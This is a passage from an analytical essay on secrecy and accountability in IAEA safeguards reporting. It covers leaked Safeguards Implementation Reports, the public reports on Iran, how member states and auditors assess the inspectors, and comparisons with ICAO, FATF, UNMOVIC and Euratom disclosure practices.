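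Goldschmidt was more worried about restrictions on access. Several states had delayed inspectors, limited their activities, kept them out of places they asked to see, or restricted or refused environmental sampling. In sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces to collect tiny particles that can reveal past work with nuclear material, so a state with something to hide has a strong reason to refuse. Goldschmidt accepted that a state could have good reasons to refuse, such as a temporary safety problem.

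He proposed that the Secretariat name in the SIR any state that had deliberately delayed access or sampling without good reason. He also proposed naming any state whose problems were serious enough to suggest undeclared nuclear material or activities, possibly in the part intended for the public.

The restricted version of this proposal seems compatible with paragraph 5, which lets the IAEA give the Board specific information about a state when the agency's work requires it. Naming states publicly is harder to reconcile with that paragraph, although the IAEA already does so for Iran and Syria.

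Deciding what counts as deliberate is harder, because the Secretariat would have to judge a government's motives, and powerful states might press it to find an innocent explanation. It could avoid some of this by reporting only which place inspectors asked to see, when they asked, what reason the state gave and when it let them in. Board members could then draw their own conclusions. Naming a state might also make it more defensive, but a government would have more reason to allow a visit if it knew others would read about a refusal.

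Goldschmidt also showed why an anonymous complaint may not be enough. Egypt's failures to report nuclear material and facilities had come before the Board in 2005. In the SIR for 2008, the Secretariat noted that Egypt's nuclear authority lacked the power to control all nuclear material and activities in the country. Goldschmidt saw Egypt's late reports in 2012 as a sign that the problem might still exist.

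The IAEA had a service that sent experts to examine and advise national authorities of this kind. It carried out eleven missions between 2004 and the end of 2009, and Goldschmidt knew of none in the following years. He wanted the Secretariat to encourage states with serious weaknesses to request a mission, and to mention in the SIR when they didn't request one.

### Did the leaks do any harm?

More SIRs then appeared online. The blog Arms Control Law posted the report for 2013, which a diplomat had supplied, on 2 June 2014, the day the Board was due to consider it. The blog added the report for 2014 in July 2015 and the report for 2015 in October 2016. The full report for 2019 appeared online in May 2020.

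These leaks were deliberate. According to Arms Control Law's *The 2014 IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report* (2015), the copy of the 2014 report came from a Vienna delegation that wanted all IAEA reports to be public. The delegation objected to some member states deciding which reports the public could see. The post adds that taxpayers in the member states pay for the IAEA. Arms Control Law's *2015 IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report* (2016) likewise credits "a party in Vienna" acting in the interests of transparency. Secrecy agreements for inspectors wouldn't prevent such leaks, because member governments hold copies too.

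The blog mostly used the reports to criticise the IAEA. It argued that the IAEA applied a stricter standard to Iran than to other states without an additional protocol by adding a judgement about undeclared material. But the passages it quoted were from the Statement and the Background, which the IAEA normally publishes, so the leak gave the blog this material early but made little difference to its argument.

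One of its questions did depend on the restricted text. From the cost table in the SIR for 2013, Arms Control Law found that the IAEA had spent €1,441,000 on safeguards in North Korea, although the Secretariat had reported carrying out no safeguards there. A plausible explanation is that the IAEA studies satellite images of North Korean nuclear sites. Still, the question was a reasonable one about public money, and an outsider could ask it only because someone had leaked the table.

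Neither these posts nor Hibbs's and Goldschmidt's articles mention a company that lost a secret, a site that became less safe or a government that withdrew cooperation. This is fairly weak evidence that the leaks were harmless, because a company might never learn how a competitor had obtained its information, and a government that became less open would have little reason to announce it.

We can partly test the claim about cooperation by looking at additional protocols. The number of states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol rose from 117 at the end of 2013 to 131 in 2019 and 138 in 2025. So states continued to accept more intrusive inspections after several full SIRs had appeared online. They had many other reasons to accept them, and the figures don't show how openly they answered inspectors' questions afterwards. But fewer governments would probably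 have signed up if the leaks had destroyed confidence in the IAEA's discretion.

The leaks could also have made the Secretariat write less frankly. Goal attainment disappeared from the SIR between the editions for 2010 and 2015, a period that includes the June 2013 leak. There is no direct evidence that the leak caused this, and the new state-level method is at least as good an explanation. The Secretariat also kept the cost and activity tables for individual states in the SIR for 2014, although they would have been an obvious thing to remove if fear of leaks had driven its decisions.

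### The reports on Iran

The Director General sends the IAEA's reports on Iran to the Board separately from the SIR, and in November 2025 the Board asked for one before each of its regular quarterly meetings. These reports are confidential at first, but reporters usually have them within hours.

On 31 May 2025, for instance, the Director General issued a long assessment of Iran's past nuclear work. The same day, *Damning report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025), a Reuters story in the Cyprus Mail, described the assessment's findings about undeclared material at three locations. It also reported that Western governments planned to use the findings in a resolution against Iran. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June. In November, Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says* (2025) covered another confidential report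 on the day of its release.

GOV/2026/33 went from restricted circulation to public release in less than a week. The Director General sent the report to member states on 4 June 2026. The same day, Reuters published *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026), and ABC News carried an Associated Press story, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026), that quoted the confidential text directly. The Board derestricted the report on 10 June.

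The public text, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), is far more detailed than what the IAEA publishes about other countries. It names Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities and identifies those hit by military attacks in June 2025. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% just before inspectors lost access. The report identifies a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran stored some of its most highly enriched uranium, and describes vehicles that the IAEA saw near the entrance in satellite images.

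Readers can also see what the inspectors couldn't do. They had visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant on 1–3 June but had no access to Iran's other declared facilities. The Secretariat stated that it had been unable to carry out its safeguards responsibilities at those facilities. It couldn't verify how large the uranium stockpile was, how many centrifuges there were or whether enrichment had stopped. The public has no comparable account of the places inspectors couldn't enter in other countries.

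Almost every argument for restricting the SIR applies more strongly to this report. It contains figures for individual types of material, the location of a sensitive store and a list of things inspectors couldn't check. The Board released it anyway, presumably because it thought publicity and pressure on Iran were worth the risk. This decision suggests that secrecy depends at least as much on a state's political position as on how sensitive the information is.

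Iran has objected to this treatment for years. In the IAEA's *Communication dated 12 September 2013 received from the Permanent Mission* (2013), Iran complained that the Director General's reports gave the number of its centrifuges and the amounts of nuclear material they processed. It considered this a breach of paragraph 5 of its safeguards agreement. It also complained that websites published the reports almost immediately, before "less privileged" member states could examine them.

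Iran has a point about the wording, since detailed figures for named plants are hard to describe as "summarized information" and Iran evidently didn't agree to their release. But the IAEA has another legal route. Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, if the Board finds that inspectors can't verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material, it can report this outside the IAEA, including to the Security Council. In 2010, the Security Council asked the Director General for all reports on safeguards in Iran. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2013) then circulated the report of 22 May 2013 as a document for general distribution. After that, restricting the IAEA's own copy would have made little sense.

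It is reasonable for a state to lose some confidentiality after the Board has found it in non-compliance, but this leaves a very large gap between Iran and other states. The public can read uranium quantities and the dates of letters in Iran's case, while a state that keeps inspectors out of part of a declared facility may stay anonymous even in the restricted SIR. Goldschmidt's proposal would narrow that gap, because the Secretariat could name such a state and describe the refusal without publishing everything it knew about the state's nuclear programme.

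## How well can member states judge a secretariat from the reports they receive?

Member governments can learn a lot about one another from the full reports, but they have little basis for judging the inspectors. When the IAEA's Board discussed the Safeguards Implementation Report (SIR) for 2025 in June 2026, three delegations published their speeches. They praised the Secretariat, criticised Iran and Russia, and asked almost nothing about how well the inspectors had done their job. Auditors and oversight offices also check the Secretariat, but their published reports mostly cover accounts and management.

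### What the Board learned about Iran and Ukraine

For 2025, the Secretariat told the Board that it could not draw any conclusion about nuclear material that Iran had previously declared at several of its facilities.

The IAEA's June 2026 report on Iran gives the background. Inspectors stopped work when Israel began its attacks on 13 June 2025, and the IAEA had decided to withdraw them all by the end of that month. In July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November. On 29 January 2026, while the Secretariat was still evaluating states for the SIR, it warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that nobody had diverted declared material. Iran replied that the attacks had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially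 impracticable".

The 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% contains at most about 265 kg of uranium-235, or roughly ten significant quantities. Inspectors normally aim to detect the diversion of a single significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. By the time of the Board meeting, they had been unable to check this stockpile for nearly a year.

The inspectors don't deserve blame for most of this. They had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of the most sensitive material, or 98%, and had to estimate only the rest, so their knowledge of it was almost up to date when the attacks began.

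Other gaps in Iran began earlier, in February 2021, when inspectors lost access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges. The IAEA can't say how many centrifuges Iran now has. It still gave Iran the ordinary conclusion about declared material for 2023 and 2024. This followed the rules, because centrifuges aren't nuclear material, but a government that read only the conclusion would not have noticed these gaps.

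The Secretariat again could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine, because inspectors could not verify certain material that the country had previously declared. It still concluded that Ukraine's declared material had remained in peaceful activities, and it found nothing that raised a proliferation concern.

Inspectors therefore could not verify some declared material in either country, but the Secretariat withheld the basic conclusion only for Iran. There are good reasons to treat the two differently. Iran's material includes highly enriched uranium, and Iran had refused to provide reports and access, while Ukraine was cooperating and did not control the conditions that kept inspectors away. But it isn't obvious which of these reasons was decisive, or whether the Secretariat would have withheld the conclusion for a cooperative state that could no longer account for ten significant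 quantities. A government would need to know the rule to check whether the Secretariat applied it evenly.

### What governments said about the report

The EU (2026), the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna and Australia's mission in Vienna (2026) gave the three public speeches on the SIR, and none of them raised this question. The table sorts what they said.

| Delegation | Praise for the Secretariat | Criticism of states | Requests to the Secretariat |
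|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Its work in Ukraine and its efforts to make progress with Iran | Iran, Russia, states with outdated small quantities protocols | More information on integrated safeguards and the state-level approach; more progress on gender equality |
| Japan | The inspectors' professionalism, including in Ukraine and Iran | Iran, Russia, states with late or missing reports | None, apart from supporting the usual partial release |
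| Australia | Its work in Ukraine and Iran, and its information on how it uses AI | Iran, Russia, states with outdated small quantities protocols | Faster progress towards gender parity; release of the Statement and Background |

Only the EU made a request that touched on the quality of inspections, and it was very mild. The EU supported the state-level approach and looked forward to "additional information" as the IAEA developed it further. Nobody asked how many of the new performance targets inspectors had met, or whether an internal review had ever changed a conclusion.

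The EU welcomed an increase in the number of women in the safeguards department and wanted more progress, including in senior management. Australia asked the IAEA to speed up. Governments normally hold a secretariat to account this way, by comparing a figure with earlier years and asking for a better one. They could presumably have done the same with goal attainment if the SIR had still included it.

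Three speeches are a small sample, and the Board meets in private, so other delegations may have asked harder questions at its meetings or in briefings beforehand. In September 2026, for example, the EU (2026) thanked the head of the safeguards department for a technical briefing on Iran. Diplomats can ask awkward questions at a briefing without embarrassing anyone, but the Secretariat decides what to present, and outsiders never learn whether the answers were adequate.

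Japan's delegate referred to an argument from earlier that morning and insisted that a comprehensive agreement plus an additional protocol is the current standard for verification. At least one other delegation had apparently questioned this. That dispute was about which rules states should accept, not how well the inspectors work under those rules.

### The complaints from Russia, China and Iran

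The sharpest public criticism of the Secretariat that week came during the separate debate on Iran. In a joint statement on 10 June, China, Iran and Russia (2026) called the Director General's reporting on the Security Council resolutions "politically driven". They argued that these resolutions no longer applied because Resolution 2231, which had endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, expired in October 2025. They also rejected the attempt by France, Germany and the United Kingdom to restore the earlier UN measures. Ulyanov (2026), in *Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation*, likewise disputed the legal validity of the agenda item and the report.

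Their main objection was that the Director General had no legal basis for this reporting. Even if correct, that objection has no bearing on whether the inspectors had measured Iran's uranium correctly. Iran did comment on the report's contents in a separate explanatory note. Najafi (2026) told the Board in *Iran Statement at the IAEA Board of Governer* that the IAEA had circulated the note as INFCIRC/1380. This procedure is useful because an inspected state can point out factual errors and other governments can compare the two accounts.

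Supporters of the Secretariat answered such attacks with praise. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States commended its "professional, independent, and impartial work" in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The IAEA Board's resolution of 10 June opens with the same three adjectives, and the EU repeated them in September. In the Danish Foreign Ministry's *Statement by Denmark* (2026), Denmark's delegate called it "alarming" that the IAEA had been unable to carry out its responsibilities in Iran.

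Because some governments are attacking the Secretariat, the others have a reason to keep their doubts to themselves. If a European diplomat asked in public why inspectors had missed a goal, Iran could quote the question against the Secretariat. This probably explains some of the silence about performance, but not why governments were equally quiet about countries that nobody was arguing over.

Member states can get detailed answers from the Secretariat when enough of them insist. From about 2012, several governments, with Russia among the most persistent, objected to the state-level approach, partly because they feared that the IAEA would treat states unequally. The Secretariat explained the approach at length in 2014, largely in response. Their questions, though, were about the method, not about how often inspectors met their goals.

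### Why governments rarely judge the inspectors

The Board only takes note of the SIR, so no government has to say whether it finds the conclusions convincing. The Board does vote when it wants to act against a state. On 9 September 2026 it decided by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger voting against, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Each government had to take a position on Iran's conduct, but the Board has no regular vote on whether the year's inspections were good enough.

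Lack of expertise is another obstacle. Australia's mission to the UN in Vienna is also its embassy for Austria and four other countries, but it can draw on specialists at home, and Australia has run a programme of technical support for IAEA safeguards for 45 years. A small country with no nuclear industry may have only one or two diplomats in Vienna, who also have to follow several other organisations, and perhaps nobody at home who has audited nuclear material.

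Turnover makes this worse, because the IAEA's General Conference elects 22 of the Board's 35 members for two-year terms, so most delegations deal with only two SIRs before they leave. To notice that goal attainment had disappeared from the SIR, a delegate would have had to compare the new report with editions from five or ten years earlier, as Heinonen later did.

Technical knowledge isn't enough either, as specialists at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found in 1978 when they tried to check the IAEA's conclusions without knowing its criteria.

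A few governments can compare the SIR with intelligence from their own spy satellites and agents, and may notice something that inspectors missed. Most other states can't, so they have to trust either the Secretariat or the governments with intelligence, which may have their own reasons for accusing another state. Commercial satellite images have narrowed this gap a little, since any government could buy pictures like the ones the IAEA used at Isfahan, but images of a tunnel entrance don't show what is inside.

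The states that know the most about nuclear technology also tend to have the most at stake in inspections. In June 2026 the Board designated some of its members for the coming year from the countries "most advanced in nuclear technology" (EU 2026). These countries probably have experts who can understand the SIR, but many also have large nuclear industries that the IAEA inspects.

Japan used part of its speech to welcome the conclusion about Japan and to call itself a "model state". Australia used the SIR to defend its own plan to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. It is discussing an "Article 14" arrangement with the IAEA, under which a state can use nuclear material outside normal safeguards for a military purpose other than weapons. Its delegate told the Board that, according to the SIR, the IAEA's discussions with states planning such submarines were entirely within the agency's mandate.

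Inspected states have some useful evidence, because they see how inspectors behave in their own facilities. But while a government will object if inspectors stay too long or accuse it wrongly, it has no reason to mention that they skipped a check or accepted a weak explanation. A secretariat that relied on complaints from the states it inspects would therefore hear too little about being too lenient.

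### Auditors and oversight offices

The IAEA's external auditor reports every year on the agency's financial statements, and the IAEA published the report for 2024 with those statements. A good audit gives governments confidence that the IAEA has accounted properly for their money, including what it spends on inspections. It can't show whether the inspections would have detected a violation.

The Office of Internal Oversight Services could go further, because it audits and evaluates how parts of the IAEA work. It planned an audit of the safeguards department's operations for 2020 but postponed it to 2021 because of the pandemic, according to a public summary of the year's work in which the office also reported completing 13 audits (IAEA, 2021).

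The office's independence has limits. Its director reports to the Director General but has unrestricted access to the Board, and must confirm the office's independence to the Board at least once a year. In the reports for 2021 and 2022, the office stated in nearly identical wording that it had remained free from external influence (IAEA 2022; IAEA 2023). But the Director General approves the office's work plan, according to the IAEA profile by the United Nations Evaluation Group, a network of evaluation offices (UNEG). The Director General therefore has a say in which parts of the IAEA the office examines.

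According to the same profile, the office considers suggestions from member states when it plans its work, and reports to them each year on whether managers have carried out its recommendations. A government could therefore suggest that the office evaluate how often inspectors meet their performance targets. This would be easier than persuading the whole Board to demand a new table in the SIR, although the Director General could still decline the suggestion.

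### The advisory group on safeguards

The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), made up of experts from member states who advise the Director General, probably has more relevant knowledge than any of the auditors. In the 1970s it helped set the significant quantities and detection times that inspectors still use, so it has experience in considering what inspectors should be able to detect.

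However, SAGSI advises the Director General, and the IAEA doesn't normally publish the advice. The group can tell the Secretariat that a method is weak, but most governments won't know about it. Australia described supplying experts to the group as a privilege. It is also an advantage, because a country with a member on SAGSI has someone at home who understands how the Secretariat thinks.

### Reviews by the US Government Accountability Office

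The most persistent public reviewer of the IAEA is the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress. It can examine the IAEA because the United States helps fund the agency. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005) credits the IAEA with uncovering undeclared nuclear activities in some countries, but also reports safeguards experts' warning that a determined country could still hide a weapons programme.

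GAO also concluded that the IAEA needed to evaluate the results of its work systematically. GAO recommended that the State Department work with the IAEA and the Board to consider developing "clear and meaningful measures" of how effective safeguards were. The department generally agreed with the report's recommendations. But the IAEA then stopped reporting goal attainment in the SIR, and it didn't finish its new performance targets until 2023, 18 years after GAO's recommendation.

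GAO has no authority over the IAEA, and the State Department represents only one member state. In 2013 GAO recommended that the department work with the IAEA to define and explain clearly how the agency would apply the state-level approach. The IAEA gave an explanation the next year, but GAO deserves little of the credit because so many governments had been asking for one.

In 2019 GAO found a similar weakness in the IAEA's nuclear security programme, which helps countries protect nuclear material from theft and sabotage. GAO recommended baselines and measurable targets for the programme, and wanted member states to receive its performance results consistently in at least one report. The State Department agreed with all five recommendations, according to HSToday's *GAO Finds Funding Resources Concerns at International Nuclear Agency*. The programme doesn't inspect anyone, so worries about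 helping cheats can't be the only reason the IAEA gives its members few performance results.

Others have reached the same view about safeguards. After studying the IAEA for nearly two years, Roberts called in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* for clearer performance metrics and for inspectors to have more authority and resources.

Resources are a major subject of *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024), GAO's latest review of safeguards. The IAEA considers its limited safeguards budget a fundamental and recurring problem, according to WTTL's *GAO Report Highlights Funding Pressures at IAEA*, a trade newsletter article. The agency's regular budget doesn't grow beyond inflation, and its policy is not to pay inspectors' salaries from voluntary contributions. A rich country can therefore donate equipment but not money to hire more inspectors. The SIR doesn't show how many inspection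 goals the IAEA misses for lack of staff, which a government would want to know when deciding whether to support a larger regular budget.

### The OPCW's equivalents

The OPCW has bodies similar to most of these. An external auditor examines its accounts, and an Office of Internal Oversight audits its programmes and reports each year to the Executive Council and the Conference. The independent experts on its Scientific Advisory Board advise the Director-General on science and technology. Unlike SAGSI's advice, the board's reports are usually public, so any government or outside chemist can read its recommendations and ask whether the Secretariat followed them. But the board doesn't grade individual inspections.

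The OPCW also gives governments a better way to question its classified verification report. The Secretariat has collected their comments in writing and supplied more information before the Council noted the report. A small delegation can consult experts at home before it comments, which is hard to do during a debate, and the written answers remain available to the next diplomat in the job. But governments can ask useful questions only about what they know, and they may know little more about the inspectors' performance than the public does.

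## Do other international inspection bodies publish more?

Some international bodies publish much more about the countries they inspect than the IAEA and the OPCW do, but hardly any more about how well their inspectors perform. The table covers five sets of reports. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, runs two kinds of audit with opposite rules on publication. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, and its partner in Asia and the Pacific publishes evaluations of its members. UNMOVIC was the UN's weapons inspectorate in Iraq from 2000. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has its own nuclear inspectors, who work for the European Commission.

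| Reports | What the public learns about states | Can a state block publication? | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO safety audits | A score for each state in several areas, and any serious unresolved concern | No, it accepts publication when it signs the audit agreement | Serious concerns after 90 days |
| ICAO security audits | Which states ICAO audited, and worldwide totals | The results are confidential anyway | Totals every three years |
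| FATF's Asia/Pacific partner | The full evaluation of each member | Apparently not | After members adopt the report and other bodies review it |
| UNMOVIC | What inspectors did and found in Iraq, and how far Iraq cooperated | No | On the last day of the quarter, in the case of the report for early 2003 |
| Euratom | A conclusion for the whole EU, with some detail on particular sites | Apparently not | Roughly four to ten months after the period ends |

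### How aviation safety audits became public

ICAO audits governments, not airlines, to check whether they have the laws, trained staff and inspection routines they need to supervise flying. ICAO's own history, *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*, describes how it came to share the results more widely. In the mid-1990s ICAO offered voluntary assessments and gave the results only to the country concerned. It carried out 67 in two years and found that poor oversight was a worldwide problem. In 1999 the audits became compulsory, and other governments began to receive a summary. When ICAO expanded the audits a few years later, it decided to share the whole report with every member government.

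In March 2006, aviation authorities from 153 states decided at a conference to tell the public. Kotaite, president of ICAO's governing Council, had proposed the conference. In *No room for complacency*, Kotaite (2006) explained that it was called because six major fatal accidents in August and September 2005 had been a "dramatic reminder" of weaknesses that auditors had been identifying since 1999.

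According to FlightGlobal, six African states, Panama and Cuba argued that governments should share the results with each other but not with the public, because bad results could hurt their airlines or tourism. They lost the argument, but ICAO still needed each state's permission to post its results.

ICAO dealt with this by setting a deadline. ICAO's *Directors General of Civil Aviation Agree on Greater Transparency* (2006) announced that states should give permission by 23 March 2008 and that ICAO would then list those that had not. About 70 states had given permission by the end of the conference. Flight Safety Foundation (2007), an aviation safety non-profit, counted 87 out of 189 at the end of 2006. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reported that every member state had given permission by mid-2008, which means about 100 did so in the year and a half after 2006. The threat of being listed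 probably helped, though the timing alone can't prove it.

At first a state could satisfy the rule with a one-page chart instead of the full report, and the Flight Safety Foundation was unsure how much accountability this would bring. States now have less choice, because by signing the audit agreement they accept that ICAO will publish their results and flag serious safety concerns that they don't quickly address.

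The public can use ICAO's online viewer, *Safety Audit Results*, to compare the scores of several countries. Governments fear this kind of ranking from the IAEA's state-by-state tables. To prevent misreadings, ICAO explains in a note beside the scores that a "significant safety concern" means the state isn't supervising safety well enough, not necessarily that a particular airline or airport is unsafe. The IAEA's figure of 71 late states had no such note beside it when it leaked in 2013.

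ICAO took longer to publish these serious concerns than to publish the scores. It began showing them to other governments after 2007 and, according to ICAO's *Strategic Objective — Safety — Safety Monitoring*, put them on its public website from January 2014. Dawn's *Pakistan asked to resolve pilot licensing issue* reports that ICAO first posts a concern on a secure site for governments, then makes it public if the state hasn't resolved it within 90 days. At the end of 2024, nine concerns remained open in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

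The IAEA could set a similar deadline. Since it needs states' consent to publish summaries about their nuclear material, it could ask all of them in advance and publish a list of those that agreed. This would work best for information like ICAO's, which is mostly about laws, staffing and procedures. For the IAEA, that would include late paperwork and the strength of a national nuclear authority, but not the amount of plutonium in a particular building.

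Financial evaluations also deal mostly with laws and institutions. FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* explains that experts from several countries assess another country, which has to prove that its system works. The Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering (APG), a regional partner of FATF, describes its publication policy in *Mutual evaluation reports*. The policy applies to all APG evaluations and doesn't mention an exception for countries that object. APG also publishes any follow-up report that changes a country's ratings, but is more flexible about those that don't.

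The financial reports contain little that would help someone attack a site, so their openness is a weak precedent for weapons inspection. They are a more relevant precedent for the burden of proof, because a country must show evidence of an effective system to get a good rating. Until 2024, by contrast, the IAEA drew favourable conclusions about states that had no duty to declare their nuclear material.

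### Why ICAO keeps its security audits confidential

ICAO has also audited states' protection against hijackers and bombs since 2002. It keeps these results from the public because an attacker could exploit any gaps they reveal. ICAO gives the full report only to the audited state. Other member governments see only two charts, one on the state's oversight system and one on its compliance with security standards.

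ICAO also warns member governments about unresolved risks. According to its *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns*, if auditors find a gap that creates an immediate risk, ICAO confirms it in writing within 15 days of the post-audit debriefing. The state then has at most another 15 days to act. If it fails to, ICAO tells all member governments that the state has an unresolved concern, but not what the concern is. Governments can therefore learn that a state has a serious problem in about a month, while they may wait more than a year to read about a refused inspection in the IAEA's yearly report.

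Secrecy makes more sense for ICAO than for much of the SIR, because the main threat to aviation comes from terrorists, who can't access ICAO's secure website. Nearly every government that might cheat already receives the SIR.

Even so, ICAO is quite open about its overall findings. In a report on its audits from 2022 to 2024, ICAO (2025) listed the states it had audited for security each year, reported that 24 serious security concerns remained open in 11 unnamed states, and described common weaknesses. For example, about 48% of audited states had not ensured that everyone who screens passengers and bags was certified, and 41% lacked an effective training programme for their security inspectors.

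These percentages would presumably not help a terrorist much, because they don't show which airports to target. ICAO's practice is therefore a good precedent for weapons inspection, where individual sites are just as sensitive. It is also more open than the public part of the SIR for 2019, which left out the number of states that had restricted inspectors' access.

### Did publication change how states behaved?

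In its history of the safety audits, ICAO claims that states fixed problems faster as the results became more transparent, but it gives no figures. In the 2025 report, ICAO called the transparency of the audits "instrumental in making aviation the safest mode of transportation".

The evidence for this is a chart of fatal accidents from 1975 to 2024. ICAO calculated how many accidents there would have been if the lowest accident rate of 1975–1999 had continued as traffic grew. The actual number fell steadily. But this comparison assumes that flying would have become no safer without the audits, although aircraft, training and air traffic control were improving too. ICAO itself credits several initiatives. The chart also can't separate the effect of publishing the results from the effect of carrying out the audits, which began years earlier.

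Changes in states' scores are a more direct test, and the results are mixed. Between 2014 and 2024, the average score across ICAO's safety audit areas rose by 7.7%. In the audits of 2022 to 2024, however, scores rose in 25 cases by an average of 11.16 and fell in 17 by an average of 16.98. Across these audits, the average score fell by about 0.2.

The two results can both be right. Besides full audits, ICAO makes validation visits to check whether states have fixed problems that auditors found earlier. These visits can raise a score but will rarely lower it, so they may account for some of the ten-year rise. The full audits may give too negative a picture, because ICAO takes risk into account when it chooses which countries to visit.

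ICAO's two programmes also allow a rough comparison of public and confidential results, since they cover almost the same countries but only the safety results are public. The first and fifth rows of the table are calculated from ICAO's totals.

| 2022–2024 | Safety (public) | Security (confidential) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious concerns open at the start | 3 | 18 |
| New serious concerns | 11 | 10 |
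| Serious concerns resolved | 5 | 4 |
| Serious concerns open at the end | 9 | 24 |
| Of those, identified before 2022 | 1 | At least 14 |
| Audits completed | 42 | 84 |
| Activities postponed at states' request | 10 | 34 |

By the end of 2024, states had resolved two of the three older safety concerns, but at most four of the 18 older security concerns. This difference is consistent with publicity encouraging governments to act, but three safety concerns are far too few to establish that, and security gaps may be harder to fix. Governments fixed another 17 preliminary security concerns before ICAO posted them on the secure site. They may have acted because other governments would otherwise have found out, or because the gaps were dangerous.

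States postponed ICAO's confidential security audits more often than its safety audits, whose scores are public. They postponed about two security activities for every five security audits completed, and about one safety activity for every four safety audits completed. Publicity isn't the only difference between the programmes, and ICAO has been working on a tougher response to safety postponements in particular. Still, if public scores made governments much more reluctant to let auditors in, we would expect them to postpone the safety audits more often.

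We can't infer from any of this how a government would react to publicity about a suspected weapons programme. An aviation authority with a poor score can usually improve it by hiring and training people, and benefits from doing so, whereas a government hiding a weapons programme would have to give up the programme to improve its record.

### Weapons inspections in public

UNMOVIC shows that weapons inspectors can report in detail, in public and quickly. It reported to the UN Security Council every three months from June 2000. Its most informative report is the *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), the first to cover three months of inspections after a four-year gap. The UN issued it for general distribution on 28 February 2003, the last day of the period it covered.

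Inspectors had carried out more than 550 inspections, all without notice, at about 350 sites, 44 of them new to the UN. Iraq had given prompt access in almost every case. The report names several places where inspectors had found something, such as empty chemical munitions at the Al Ukhaidhir military stores. It also describes the Al Samoud 2, a missile Iraq had declared, which could fly further than the permitted 150 km. UNMOVIC had ordered Iraq to begin destroying these missiles by 1 March.

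Readers could also learn where Iraq had been less helpful. UNMOVIC asked 28 people to private interviews. All of them refused at first, though three later agreed. UNMOVIC distinguished cooperation on "process", such as letting inspectors into sites, from cooperation on "substance", such as producing evidence that old weapons no longer existed. Iraq had done fairly well on process and much worse on substance. This distinction is more useful than a single judgement about whether a state cooperated, and the SIR could make it without naming sites.

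UNMOVIC still withheld the names of the dozen or so countries that it said had supplied intelligence, and it named sites after inspectors had visited them. The inspectors had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew of any visit in advance. An inspectorate can publish past inspections without compromising future ones, as long as it doesn't reveal how it will choose the next site.

The speed had a small drawback, because the report was soon out of date. When Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, presented it to the Security Council, it was ten days old and needed an oral update. But a yearly report would have been useless to a Council that was deciding about war within weeks.

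Because the inspectors' reports were public, outsiders could later compare them with what others found. Blix (2003) said in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its weapons of mass destruction programmes. The American-led teams that searched Iraq after the invasion found no stockpiles either. Outsiders could also see that the inspectors had been careful, since they had reported neither that Iraq had a hidden arsenal nor that it had accounted for everything.

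The Security Council imposed both the inspections and the quarterly reports on Iraq, which had no say in either. Iraq's position was closer to Iran's today than to an ordinary IAEA member's. Few governments would voluntarily agree to so much publicity when nobody had accused them of anything.

Euratom is a better comparison for routine inspections. Its inspectors check the same kinds of material as the IAEA's, often at the same plants, and the European Commission sends its report on Euratom safeguards to the European Parliament. *Euratom Safeguards Office. Report 1999-2000*, which the Commission presented in July 2001, covered two years. Later editions covered one year each. The Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Euratom Safeguards in 2013* came out in April 2014, about two months before the IAEA usually publishes its Safeguards Statement.

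A committee report by the European Parliament (2002) repeats some of the detail for 1999–2000. Over those two years, Euratom's inspectors spent 17,000 person-days on inspections. More than 60% of these, or over 5,000 a year, were at two plutonium plants, Sellafield in the United Kingdom and La Hague in France, which are among the most sensitive civilian nuclear sites in Europe. The IAEA restricts such figures even for whole states, but Euratom published an approximate combined figure for just two plants.

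Both sites were in states that already had nuclear weapons, so a reader was unlikely to use the figure to accuse either government of building a secret bomb. EU members also share a parliament and a court, and they are mostly allies. A worldwide inspectorate would find it harder to get permission to publish the same figure for, say, India and Pakistan. But Euratom's example shows that inspection effort at a known plant isn't always too sensitive to publish.

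Euratom's reports have even revealed a little about the SIR. The European Parliament's *Euratom Safeguards Office. Report 1999-2000* (2002) summarises Euratom's report for 2001. According to that summary, the IAEA had identified areas for improvement in the EU in its SIR for 2000, concerning technical matters and verification procedures. The criticism may well have come from the part of the SIR meant only for governments.

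### What these bodies publish about their own inspectors

These bodies mainly publish information about states. A country's aviation score measures its government's performance, and it could be wrong if the auditors were careless or lenient.

ICAO publishes some figures about its own work, but most of them measure activity. It reported 97 safety activities and 114 security activities for 2022–2024. The safety total includes 14 workshops. The security total includes 22 courses, seminars and online training sessions, four of which were not due until early 2025, according to ICAO's table. ICAO publishes the full breakdown of both totals, which the IAEA does not do for its own.

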